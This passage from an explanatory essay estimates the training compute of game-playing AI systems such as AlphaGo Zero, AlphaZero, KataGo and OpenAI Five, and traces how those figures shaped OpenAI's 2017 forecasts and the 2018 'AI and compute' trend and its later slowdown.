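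If "twice as good" refers to winning, the claim may be too modest. Rerun's rating rose from 232 on day 20 to 258 on day 42. It ran on the same machines throughout, so its total compute roughly doubled. A gap of 8.3 points means an 80% win rate, and a gap of 26 means about 99%. Doubling the machines instead of the training time would have raised the rating less. If it sped up training by a factor of 1.36, it would have added about 11 points on the same curve, which means a win rate of a little over 85%. This estimate is rough because it combines a speed-up from early in training with a learning curve from late in training, and because the team also changed the horizon and other settings between those dates.

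It is plausible that each doubling of the cores produced a large gain in playing strength, but the experiments don't support a fixed relationship between cores and skill. The gain depended on which machines were scarce, how far training had progressed and what the team changed along the way.

### Later scaling studies

Researchers have since looked for such a relationship between compute and performance in reinforcement learning. The most regular results come from games, when performance is measured by a rating. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies of board games, by Andy Jones in 2021 and by Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros in 2023. Both trained versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns by self-play, and found that its Elo rating rose predictably with training compute. Jones also found that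 this relationship changed predictably with the size of the game.

Single-player games have no opponent to beat, and their scores can jump when a bot discovers a new trick. So in 2023, Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman measured a bot's performance as the least compute needed to train an equally good one. By this definition, doubling the compute doubles a bot's performance, as long as the team uses it efficiently.

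Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead invented contests in which two bots play the same set of levels separately, and whichever scores higher on a level wins it. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the rating by 241 points in Starpilot, a shooting game, and by 224 in Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. A bot with a lead of either size would win nearly 80% of contests. Doubling compute adds about 70 points, enough to win 60% of contests, so the gains were much smaller than Rerun's.

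The law also began to fail at larger scales. Zheng and colleagues fitted it to runs of up to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, and at 10<sup>19</sup> the bots fell about 80 points short of its prediction in both games. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute added only 98 points. Even the largest runs used less than a six-thousandth of the compute of OpenAI Five.

The results on batch size indicate how much a team can speed up training by adding machines. With ten times the compute, the best batch was about 2.5 times larger in Starpilot and 1.8 times larger in Craftax, and the best network was about 2.7 times larger in each. The remaining compute went into 1.5 to two times as many updates, which have to happen one after another. A team with ten times the compute should therefore expect to use more machines and also to run more updates.

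In Craftax, a smaller network sometimes overtook a larger one as compute grew, then fell behind again. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the bots stopped practising combat once they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. Swapping one skill for another doesn't require a larger network. Because this effect depends on a particular game's reward structure, they doubt that one scaling law fits every game.

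Language models now also train by reinforcement learning, for example by attempting mathematics problems and receiving a reward for correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how this scales. They found that the share of problems solved, *R*, follows an S-shaped curve in compute *C*:

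$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^b}$$

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the share solved at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *b* sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the next 50,000. The contrast with games comes partly from the measure, because the share of problems solved can't exceed 100%, while a rating can keep rising as long as the player can get stronger.

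More machines can't raise the ceiling *A* if the method limits it. In one test, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by calculating the network's last layer more precisely. They also found that some methods outperformed others at small compute budgets but fell behind at large ones. Training with larger batches progressed more slowly at first but levelled off at a higher performance. Week-long tests like OpenAI's, which measured the time to reach fairly low ratings, could easily miss such a benefit.

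The two projects' findings on stale data are compatible, though the projects measured staleness in different units. The best setting for Khatri and colleagues' language model let the data fall up to eight updates behind. OpenAI counted in versions of 32 updates each, so eight updates is a quarter of one Dota version, well inside the range OpenAI aimed for.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which performance rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of compute. Both fit the data very well because most training runs stop before performance visibly levels off. Extrapolating to up to about twice the compute was reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

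In 2017, OpenAI needed to extrapolate much further. It had results from the duel and wanted to know how much compute the team game would need, with five heroes a side and a far larger map. Of these studies, only Jones's work on board sizes covers a change in the game itself, and only for games whose rules stay the same as the board grows.

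## Go, StarCraft and other games: where their compute went

OpenAI's main rival in games was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. DeepMind worked on Atari video games first, then on Go, and by 2019 on the strategy game StarCraft II. It didn't release its Go programs, so outsiders built their own versions, including KataGo and Facebook's ELF OpenGo. Much of DeepMind's work ran on TPUs (tensor processing units), chips Google designed for neural networks.

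| System | Chips used in training | Time | Games played | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (Atari) | 1 GPU, 1 CPU core | about 10 days | 200 million frames | 0.000027 |
| AlphaGo, 2015 version | 50 GPUs | about 29 days | 31 million | 1–5 |
| AlphaGo Zero, small run | 64 GPUs to learn, about 2,000 TPUs to play | 3 days | 4.9 million | 310–370 |
| AlphaGo Zero, large run | not published | 40 days | 29 million | 1,700–3,800 |
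| AlphaZero (Go), 2017 | 64 TPUs to learn, 5,000 to play | 34 hours | 21 million | 460–670 |
| AlphaZero (Go), 2018 | 16 TPUs to learn, 5,000 to play | 13 days | – | about 4,200 |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | 384 TPUs | 44 days | – | 700–2,300 |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days | – | about 1,100 |
| KataGo | up to 28 GPUs | 19 days | 4.2 million | about 20 |
| OpenAI Five | up to 1,536 GPUs to learn | 180 days | about 500 million | 770 |

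The totals for DQN and OpenAI Five are OpenAI's and count only the learning. The others are rough calculations from published figures.

### Atari and the first AlphaGo

DQN learned to play Atari games from screen images. OpenAI calculated the compute for its 2013 network from five million updates of 32 samples each. A GPU delivering 3.3 teraflop/s could do that arithmetic in 12 minutes, but actual training took far longer. *Doing more with more*, an Nvidia conference talk, describes a set-up for the 2015 version in which one CPU core ran one copy of the game and one GPU did the learning. This set-up got through 200 million frames in about ten days, or some 230 per second. A later method, A3C, covered the same number of frames in 16 hours on 16 CPU cores, without a GPU.

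The AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 needed a small cluster. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe three stages, all on 50 GPUs:

1. A policy network learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs from 28 million positions, which took about three weeks.
2. The network improved by playing 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, which took a day.
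3. A second network, the value network, learned to predict the winner from a position, which took a week.

The third stage needed many games because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result. A value network trained on whole human games therefore memorised the results instead of learning to evaluate positions. To avoid this, the team generated more than 30 million further games and used one position from each.

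The 31 million games took little compute because AlphaGo didn't search during them. It ran the policy network once per move, at about 2.8 billion FLOP. Assuming about 200 moves per game, the games total roughly 0.2 petaflop/s-days. The operations in all three stages add up to about 1 petaflop/s-day. An estimate based on 50 GPUs running for 29 days gives 2 to 5 petaflop/s-days, assuming they ran at a third of the 5 to 10 teraflop/s typical of GPUs in those years.

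### What a game of Go cost AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, learned without any human games. Its small training run used at least sixty times as much compute as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, despite playing fewer than a sixth as many games. Nearly all of the extra compute went to searching before every move.

The method is called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network runs once on that position to estimate which moves are good and who will win. The program then uses the predicted winner to update its ratings of the moves that led there. After 1,600 simulations, it chooses a move, favouring those it explored most. The network is then trained to predict how much the search explored each move and who won the game. The search usually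 plays better than the network alone, so the network usually has a stronger player to imitate.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives nearly everything needed to calculate the compute used. The network's main layers each apply 256 filters to the 361 points of the board, and every filter takes in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood of 256 values, so each layer requires 213 million multiply-and-add steps. The small run's network had 38 such layers, which makes 8.1 billion steps, or 16.2 billion FLOP.

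The missing number is the average length of a game. An outsider's estimate of the bill, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), assumes 211 moves. The cost of generating the games is then

$$4.9\text{ million games} \times 211\text{ moves} \times 1{,}600\text{ evaluations} \times 16.2\text{ billion FLOP} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{22}\text{ FLOP}$$

or about 310 petaflop/s-days. With 250 moves per game it would be about 370.

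Playing the games took nearly 400 times as much arithmetic as learning from them. The program made 700,000 updates of 2,048 positions each, about 1.4 billion positions in all. At three times the arithmetic of an evaluation per position, learning comes to 0.8 petaflop/s-days. DeepMind did the learning on 64 GPUs over three days, which works out at 4.2 teraflop/s per GPU, a believable speed for GPUs of that time.

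Testing used less compute, adding about 6% to the number of games. After every 1,000 updates, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them.

The large run lasted 40 days, with 29 million games and a network twice as deep. The same calculation gives about 3,800 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's compute analysis puts AlphaGo Zero at 300,000 times AlexNet, or about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, presumably for this run. The gap of slightly more than a factor of two is within the accuracy OpenAI aimed for. The 3,800 figure is probably somewhat too high, because the large run stored evaluations and reused them when different sequences of moves led to the same position.

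### Search in Go, simulation in Dota 2 and StarCraft

The rules of Go take almost no compute to run. The 2015 AlphaGo had a fast, crude way of choosing moves that let one CPU thread play about 1,000 games per second from an empty board. A training game of Dota 2, by contrast, took 40 to 85 minutes of CPU core time.

A self-play game of Go took AlphaGo Zero about 20 times as much network arithmetic as a game of Dota took OpenAI Five, including the learning. AlphaGo Zero used about 26 trillion FLOP to choose one move, some 80,000 times as much as OpenAI Five used for one hero's decision. Dota's length offsets part of this difference, since ten heroes make about 200,000 decisions in a game.

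OpenAI could not easily have added AlphaGo Zero's kind of search to its Dota bot. If each of 1,600 simulations moved the game forward by one time step of four frames, at one millisecond per frame, a single decision would take 6.4 seconds of processor time and a whole game about 36 hours. The bot also has no information about most of the enemy's units, so it would lack the full game state needed to start a simulation. AlphaGo Zero can try out any sequence of moves because it has the whole board position and the exact rules.

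Search also changes how much a program can learn from each game. OpenAI Five could judge an action only by what happened afterwards, which also depended on thousands of other actions. AlphaGo Zero's network could learn from its search at every move, because the search chose better moves than the network did alone. This probably helps explain why AlphaGo Zero needed only about a hundredth as many games, although the two games differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

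AlphaStar was built much more like OpenAI Five. It chose its actions without search, and many CPU cores ran the game while other chips ran the network. DeepMind first trained it to imitate human players, then had it learn by playing. For each agent, roughly 4,200 CPU cores ran 16,000 matches of StarCraft II at once, and 32 third-generation TPUs ran and trained its network. The twelve agents together used 384 TPUs and about 50,000 cores, close to the 51,200 cores that OpenAI used for Rerun.

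Three of AlphaStar's twelve agents were main agents, one for each race a StarCraft player can choose. DeepMind trained the other nine to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole group. AlphaStar was eventually rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. OpenAI Five needed less compute to get varied opponents because it played 20% of its games against its own older versions.

Its total is the least certain in the table. At a third of rated speed, 384 TPUs running for 44 days deliver about 700 petaflop/s-days if "TPU" means a single chip, and about 2,300 if it means a board of four.

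### How outsiders estimated AlphaGo Zero's bill

DeepMind published the hardware AlphaGo Zero used for learning and for matches, but not how many TPUs played its training games. The four TPUs often mentioned were for matches. They can easily be mistaken for the training hardware, especially because *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, mentions them directly after the training time. But at 0.4 seconds per move, one machine would make 648,000 moves in three days, enough for about 3,000 games, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games.

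*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates the cost from the number of games played. Playing 4.9 million games of 211 moves within 72 hours, at 0.4 seconds per move, takes 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs at four per machine. At Google's cloud price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, this small run would cost about $3 million. The large run would cost about $35 million because it had about six times as many games and its network was half as fast.

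An earlier essay, *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), uses the same method and arrives at an estimate of about 2,000 TPUs. It assumes 250 moves per game, which raises the estimate slightly, but only one TPU per search. According to the essay, Aja Huang, a member of DeepMind's team, confirmed the figure.

Figures for AlphaZero, the version of the program that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), can be used to check whether each search ran on one TPU or four. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report using 5,000 TPUs for self-play. The chess run lasted nine hours and produced 44 million games, at 40 milliseconds per move. If each TPU ran one search at a time, the average game lasted 92 moves, counting both players' moves, which is reasonable for chess. If each search took four TPUs, the average would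 be 23 moves, which is far too short.

In Go, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations in 0.2 seconds and AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 in 0.4 seconds. Both speeds equal 4,000 simulations per second, so AlphaGo Zero probably also used one TPU per search. This supports the estimate of 2,000 TPUs and cuts the estimated costs by a factor of four, to about $750,000 for the small run and $9 million for the large one.

Even these bills use customer prices, and Google's own cost per hour was presumably lower. The $6.50 price was also for a later generation of TPU than the one that played AlphaZero's games. The bills leave out salaries, failed experiments and the preliminary run in which DeepMind tuned the search.

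The 2017 AlphaZero paper reports 34 hours of training for Go. The journal version of December 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reports 13 days on the same number of self-play TPUs. AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, after eight hours in the 2017 paper and after 30 in the journal version. The two papers therefore seem to describe different Go runs, although their times for chess and shogi are the same.

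At 4,000 evaluations per second, each TPU performed about 65 trillion operations per second. That gives 460 petaflop/s-days for the shorter run and 4,200 for the longer one. Estimating the shorter run from its number of games, at 211 moves each, gives 670 petaflop/s-days. These operations aren't all FLOP, because the first-generation TPU was designed for eight-bit integers, which take less circuitry than floating-point numbers. It would have been harder to get the same number of operations from the GPUs that OpenAI was renting.

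### Did DeepMind rent 5,000 GPUs?

In the July 2017 email asking for 5,000 GPUs, Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had "rented 5k GPUs from Brain for AlphaGo". Brain was Google's other AI laboratory. Sutskever had worked at Google and co-wrote the 2016 AlphaGo paper, so he knew the early project, but by the time of the email he had been at OpenAI for about a year and a half. He gives no source for the remark in the email, which OpenAI later published, and he begins the next sentence, about computing quotas at DeepMind, with "Apparently".

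None of DeepMind's papers mentions 5,000 GPUs. The 2015 AlphaGo trained on 50 GPUs, and its strongest version used 176 in matches. AlphaGo Lee played on 48 TPUs, and AlphaGo Zero trained on 64 GPUs. The AlphaZero paper reports 5,000 TPUs, not GPUs, and it came out five months after the email.

The remark may still be roughly right about scale. In January 2017, AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. It used the same learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, with some help from human games, so it must also have needed a huge number of self-play games. DeepMind hasn't published what hardware it used to train Master. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), a study of how volunteers recreated these programs, says that DeepMind had thousands of TPUs for AlphaGo and trained it for months.

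Five thousand GPUs would also have been a sensible number for this kind of job. If each delivered 3.3 teraflop/s, they could have generated the games for AlphaGo Zero's small run in about 19 days. Sutskever may have heard a figure for TPUs and remembered it as GPUs, or DeepMind may have rented GPUs for work it never described.

The remark may have mattered more for OpenAI's plans than for the history of Go, because it contains the same number that Sutskever requested for OpenAI in the same email. It was also one of the few pieces of evidence he could cite, since the only published figure for AlphaGo's training hardware at the time was 50 GPUs for about a month. DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero came out in October and December, after Musk had asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers and Altman had proposed $300 million of compute.

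### The same game on 28 GPUs

The first large reproduction suggested that DeepMind had needed compute on the scale it used. Facebook's ELF OpenGo trained on 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs for about two weeks. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that it reached superhuman level and beat professional players. The team's release of its code, models and self-play games, described in *ELF OpenGo* (2019), let others measure their programs against Facebook's. Another project, Leela Zero, used GPU time that volunteers donated over several years.

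KataGo later outperformed ELF after using about 1.4 GPU-years of training, compared with ELF's roughly 74. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) trained KataGo for 19 days on an average of 26 or 27 V100s, starting from random play as ELF had. In three matches of 400 games on equal hardware, KataGo beat ELF's final version in 60% to 64% of games.

Most of the savings came from getting more out of each search and each game:

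- *Fewer long searches.* A game has only one result, so learning to predict the winner requires many games. Learning to choose moves requires deep searches. KataGo made a full search of up to 1,000 positions on a quarter of its turns and a quick one of up to 200 on the rest, and it learned only from the full ones. That is at most 400 positions per turn on average, compared with ELF's 1,600.
- *More detailed feedback.* KataGo also learned to predict the final score and which player would own each point of the board. If it lost because it misjudged one corner, it could see which corner.
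- *A small network first.* The first network cost about 4% as much per evaluation as the last. KataGo moved to larger ones as they caught up in training, and reached full size only after about seven and a half days of cheaper play had taught it the basics.

Wu tested six techniques by leaving out one at a time in two-day runs. Multiplying their separate effects gives a speed-up of about nine times, with a factor of 3.6 from the four general techniques and 2.6 from the two specific to Go. The full gain over ELF was about 50 times, so a factor of more than five remains unexplained. Wu suspects that several techniques help more in longer runs and that differences in engineering account for some of the rest.

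The factor of 50 compares KataGo with ELF, not with DeepMind's programs. Wu gives 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero, about 30 times KataGo's compute if a TPU counts as one GPU. But 5,000 TPUs come to 19 TPU-years over 34 hours and 178 over 13 days. On the same assumption, KataGo used between 14 and 127 times less compute, depending on the run.

It is also uncertain whether KataGo is as strong as AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), an interview about rebuilding AlphaGo, the robotics researcher Eric Jang credits KataGo with a 40-fold reduction in compute but says he doesn't know whether it is stronger than either program. He calls it very strong and says that most Go players who practise against an AI now use it.

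KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years also depended on what others had already learned. Wu knew that self-play from scratch worked in Go, roughly which network and search settings to use, and how strong the result could be, all of which DeepMind had to find out. OpenAI's Rerun benefited similarly from OpenAI Five, but this reduced its compute only about fivefold.

### Comparing one game with another

The ranking of these projects depends on whether the compute for choosing actions is counted. OpenAI's figure of 770 petaflop/s-days for OpenAI Five covers only the GPUs that adjusted the policy. Counted that way, AlphaGo Zero's small run used 0.8, about a thousandth as much, and its large run used about 7. Including the compute for choosing actions raises OpenAI Five to about 1,050 and the large AlphaGo Zero run to between 1,700 and 3,800, which puts Go ahead. Neither method includes the CPU cores that ran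 Dota, which made up about 30% of the cost of training OpenAI Five.

The projects also stopped training at different points. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee halfway through its small run, after roughly 155 petaflop/s-days. AlphaZero needed somewhere between 110 and 400 petaflop/s-days to do the same, depending on the run. DeepMind used the remaining compute to improve the programs far beyond the level that beat Lee Sedol. OpenAI stopped its main run soon after beating the world champions in a version of Dota with 17 heroes.

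A harder game doesn't necessarily take more compute. Dota has hidden information, far longer games and many more possible actions than Go, yet OpenAI Five used less compute than the largest Go runs. Superhuman Go programs have used from about 20 to about 4,200 petaflop/s-days, a much wider gap than the one between Go and Dota. Even if OpenAI had known exactly how much compute DeepMind used for Go, it could not have worked out from that how many servers Dota would need.

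## From game-playing runs to estimates of frontier training compute

### The forecasts of July 2017

In the July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever asked for 5,000 GPUs and also estimated what AGI would cost. Hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, but he saw reason to believe that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough. If chips became ten times faster each year, as he expected, a single overnight experiment might use enough compute to produce AGI in as little as four years, given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments in a "competitive multiagent simulation", which fairly describes the Dota project.

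Chips have improved far more slowly than that. The P100, Nvidia's leading chip when Sutskever was writing, had a rated speed of about 0.01 petaflop/s. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits to AI's growth, gives 0.3 petaflop/s for the A100s that trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in 2022, 1 for the H100, and 2.5 for the Blackwell chips of 2026. Rated speed therefore rose 30-fold in five years, while Sutskever's forecast implied a 100,000-fold rise. Over nine years, it rose 250-fold. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the newer ratings are for 16-bit numbers, which take less circuitry to process than the 32-bit numbers in the P100's rating.

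The $10 billion estimate probably depended on the chip forecast. If chips became ten times faster each year at the same price, a dollar would buy 10,000 times as much computing after four years. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI compute, performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which would multiply it by about five over four years. So if Sutskever had in mind $10 billion worth of chips as forecast for 2021, the same computing power would have cost about $20 trillion at the slower growth rate.

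OpenAI eventually got roughly the computing power he imagined, by using more chips. Suppose he was thinking of 5,000 GPUs as fast as a K80, each sped up 10,000 times by 2021. At a third of their rated speed, they would deliver about 140,000 petaflop/s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 was equivalent to 386,000 H100s, which would deliver about 130,000 petaflop/s at the same utilisation. That is 77 times as many chips as he had asked for, each about 120 times as fast as a K80, and they arrived about three and a half years late.

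Brockman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year, up from about $30 million in 2017, as Bloomberg Law reported. OpenAI is aiming for roughly $600 billion in total through 2030, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026). The spending expected for 2026 alone is five times the $10 billion that Sutskever expected the hardware for AGI to cost. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because much of the $50 billion pays for answering questions from around a billion users. Epoch AI estimates that research and training took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If the share is the same in 2026, they will cost about $25 billion that year, still well above Sutskever's figure.

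The July email fits OpenAI's later claim that the Dota work had shown it would need billions of dollars for compute, but the email doesn't show how to calculate $10 billion from the Dota results. The Dota experiments could show that a bot kept improving as it got more machines, but nobody knew how to work out from that how many machines a far more general system would need. Musk's figure from December 2018 has held up better. He told OpenAI that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that it needed "billions per year immediately".

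### The trend that OpenAI measured in 2018

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, looked at how fast training compute had been growing. Their analysis, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), covers 15 well-known systems from 2012 to 2017 that used a lot of compute for their time. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold. At the pace of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, it would have grown sevenfold. (The first version had slightly different numbers, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves: 3.5 months for AI, and 18 months and 12-fold for Moore's law.)

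For most of the systems, Amodei and Hernandez could count operations, as they did for AlexNet, and in most cases they also checked the result with the people who had built the system. For Xception, an image classifier from Google, they used the hardware and training time instead:

$$60\text{ K80s} \times 0.0085\text{ petaflop/s} \times 30\text{ days} \times 0.33 \approx 5.0\text{ petaflop/s-days}$$

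The estimates of training compute may be off by a factor of two or three, but the growth was so large that this hardly affects the trend. If the true increase was 100,000-fold or 900,000-fold instead of 300,000-fold, the doubling time would be about 3.6 or 3.0 months.

The growth in training compute came partly from better chips, but mostly from researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Game-playing programs were especially well suited to using many chips in 2017, because self-play games don't depend on each other and thousands of chips can play them separately. OpenAI called AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero the most visible public example of this massive parallelism.

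### How much of the trend comes from games

The table shows the six largest of the 15 systems. None of the other nine used more than about 0.3 petaflop/s-days.

| System | Date | Task | Petaflop/s-days | Doubling time since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Go | 1,860 | 3.3 months |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | Go, chess and shogi | about 420 | 3.8 months |
| Google's translation system | September 2016 | translation | 79 | 3.5 months |
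| Neural Architecture Search | November 2016 | designing image classifiers | 22–31 | 4.0–4.1 months |
| OpenAI's 1v1 bot | August 2017 | Dota 2 | about 7 | 5.7 months |
| Xception | October 2016 | image classification | 5 | 4.9 months |

OpenAI didn't publish the calculations for the three game-playing programs, so their values come from other sources. The value for AlphaGo Zero is from *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018). *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) states that AlphaZero used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero's value is calculated from that ratio. Epoch AI gives 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP for the 1v1 bot.

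The last column is the time since AlexNet divided by the number of doublings. For AlphaGo Zero, with AlexNet at 0.0056 petaflop/s-days (midway between its two estimates), it is

$$\frac{60.6\text{ months}}{\log_2(1{,}860 / 0.0056)} = \frac{60.6}{18.3} \approx 3.3\text{ months}$$

Every system from 2017 in OpenAI's chart is a game player, and so are the two largest systems overall. Without the game players, the translation system would be the largest, and compute up to that system would have doubled every 3.5 months, almost the same as the rate up to AlphaGo Zero. But the translation system dates from September 2016, and the chart shows nothing larger outside games after that. Measured up to December 2017, compute outside games doubled every 4.5 months.

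The value for the translation system is also partly a guess. Google's paper describes a training run on 96 K80s for nine days, or about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times more data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times more compute. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied by the square root of 10 × 100, about 32, which is the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. The doubling time up to September 2016 would be 4.0 months with a factor of 10, 3.1 months with a factor of 100, and 5.5 months for the run described in the paper.

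Neural Architecture Search is also an odd case, because the project trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, while Amodei and Hernandez wanted to measure the compute that goes into a single model.

Comparing two systems at a time gives a lot of weight to the ones chosen. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all 15 values uses the whole chart. With the values above, the published calculations for the other systems and Epoch AI's value for GoogLeNet, an image classifier, such a line has a doubling time of 3.4 months, the same as OpenAI's. Some variations on it show how much the games matter:

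- Without the four game-playing systems, the doubling time is 4.1 months.
- Without the games and without the guessed factor of 32, it is 4.7 months.

The fourth game-playing system, the 2013 Atari player DQN, made the trend steeper by lowering its early end. It used about 200 times less compute than AlexNet, despite coming out more than a year later.

Training compute was growing very fast whether or not game-playing runs are included, by a factor of about 7.6 a year without them and 11.5 with them. Including the games made more difference to the level the trend had reached than to its growth rate. The trend line passes through about 110 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, and AlphaGo Zero used 17 times that.

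AlphaGo Zero's place also depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or 7.5 petaflop/s-days, about 250 times less than OpenAI's value. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference on its page, but it probably left out the compute for self-play games, since its number is close to the 7 petaflop/s-days used to adjust the network in AlphaGo Zero's large run. With Epoch AI's lower values for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the line fitted to all 15 systems has a doubling time of 4.4 months. OpenAI's broader count seems better for estimating how much hardware a project needs, since AlphaGo Zero could not have learned anything without the self-play games.

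The chart also leaves out important work that needed little compute. OpenAI lists several examples separately, including the Transformer, a network design that Google published in June 2017. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total. The largest training runs were later for language models built on that design.

### How long spending could keep up

Amodei and Hernandez expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon. The largest runs in 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. Brockman made a stronger prediction at a congressional hearing that year, saying OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years using only proven hardware technologies.

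Ryan Carey worked out what that would cost. A 3.5-month doubling time means about ten times more compute each year, while the price of computing was falling tenfold only every four to 12 years. The cost of the largest run would therefore grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments before the final run, and considered two possible limits:

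- *$20 billion*, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would reach it in 3.7 to 4.6 years.
- *$200 billion*, or 1% of US GDP, roughly what the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The trend would reach it in five to six years.

New hardware that made computing 1,000 times cheaper would add three to four years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most.

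His calculation mistakes the number of years per tenfold increase (0.97) for the number of tenfold increases per year (1.03). Correcting this small error shortens the time to reach $20 billion to between 3.5 and 4.2 years. The starting cost also makes little difference, since the trend could continue for only a little over a year longer if AlphaGo Zero cost $1 million instead of $10 million.

Carey presented these numbers as upper bounds, and the trend ended much sooner. Tenfold annual growth for five years after AlphaGo Zero would have led to a run of 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in October 2022. The largest run that Epoch AI lists up to that date is Google's language model Minerva, with 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about 6,000 times less. The trend ended before money ran out. On Carey's assumptions, the largest run of May 2020 would have cost several hundred million dollars, but published estimates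 for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from that month, range from about $5 million to $12 million.

Carey also used AlphaGo Zero to estimate how much compute AGI might take. He started with a simulated human brain that learns for 18 years. At 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, the median of published estimates for simulating a brain, this would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days. But AI programs learn more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which is nearly 300 years of play at an hour per game. Simulating a brain for that long would take about 100 million petaflop/s-days.

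He was unsure whether this second estimate was too high or too low. General intelligence should require more examples than Go does, but an AGI might not have to start from nothing as AlphaGo Zero did, and simulating a brain may be a wasteful way to get its abilities. The main problem is that the number of games a program needs to learn Go is a poor guide to how much experience a general system would need. Even without this problem, the result would be very uncertain, because published estimates for simulating a brain range from 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second.

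In July 2018, Carey expected that if the trend continued, it would pass the median estimate for 18 years of learning within three and a half years. Seven years later, in July 2025, the largest known training run reached nearly 90% of that estimate.

### The pause after AlphaGo Zero

In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) added newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found that growth had nearly stopped. Compute for the largest runs had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the following three years. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Returning to the trend line by early 2021 would have required training a model with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov expected to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

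Lyzhov was right that OpenAI's trend had failed as a forecast, but starting from AlphaGo Zero exaggerates the slowdown, because much of the apparent pause was the time other projects took to catch up with one unusually large run. AlphaGo Zero used 17 times the compute given by the line fitted to OpenAI's 15 systems, while GPT-3 used about one-nineteenth. From the line's value for October 2017 to GPT-3 in May 2020, compute grew 33-fold, doubling about every six months, whereas from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 it didn't quite double.

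*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used a larger dataset of 123 systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. For the period OpenAI studied, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, the same data give a doubling time of 3.7 months, which is close to OpenAI's estimate, so most of the disagreement is about the years after 2017.

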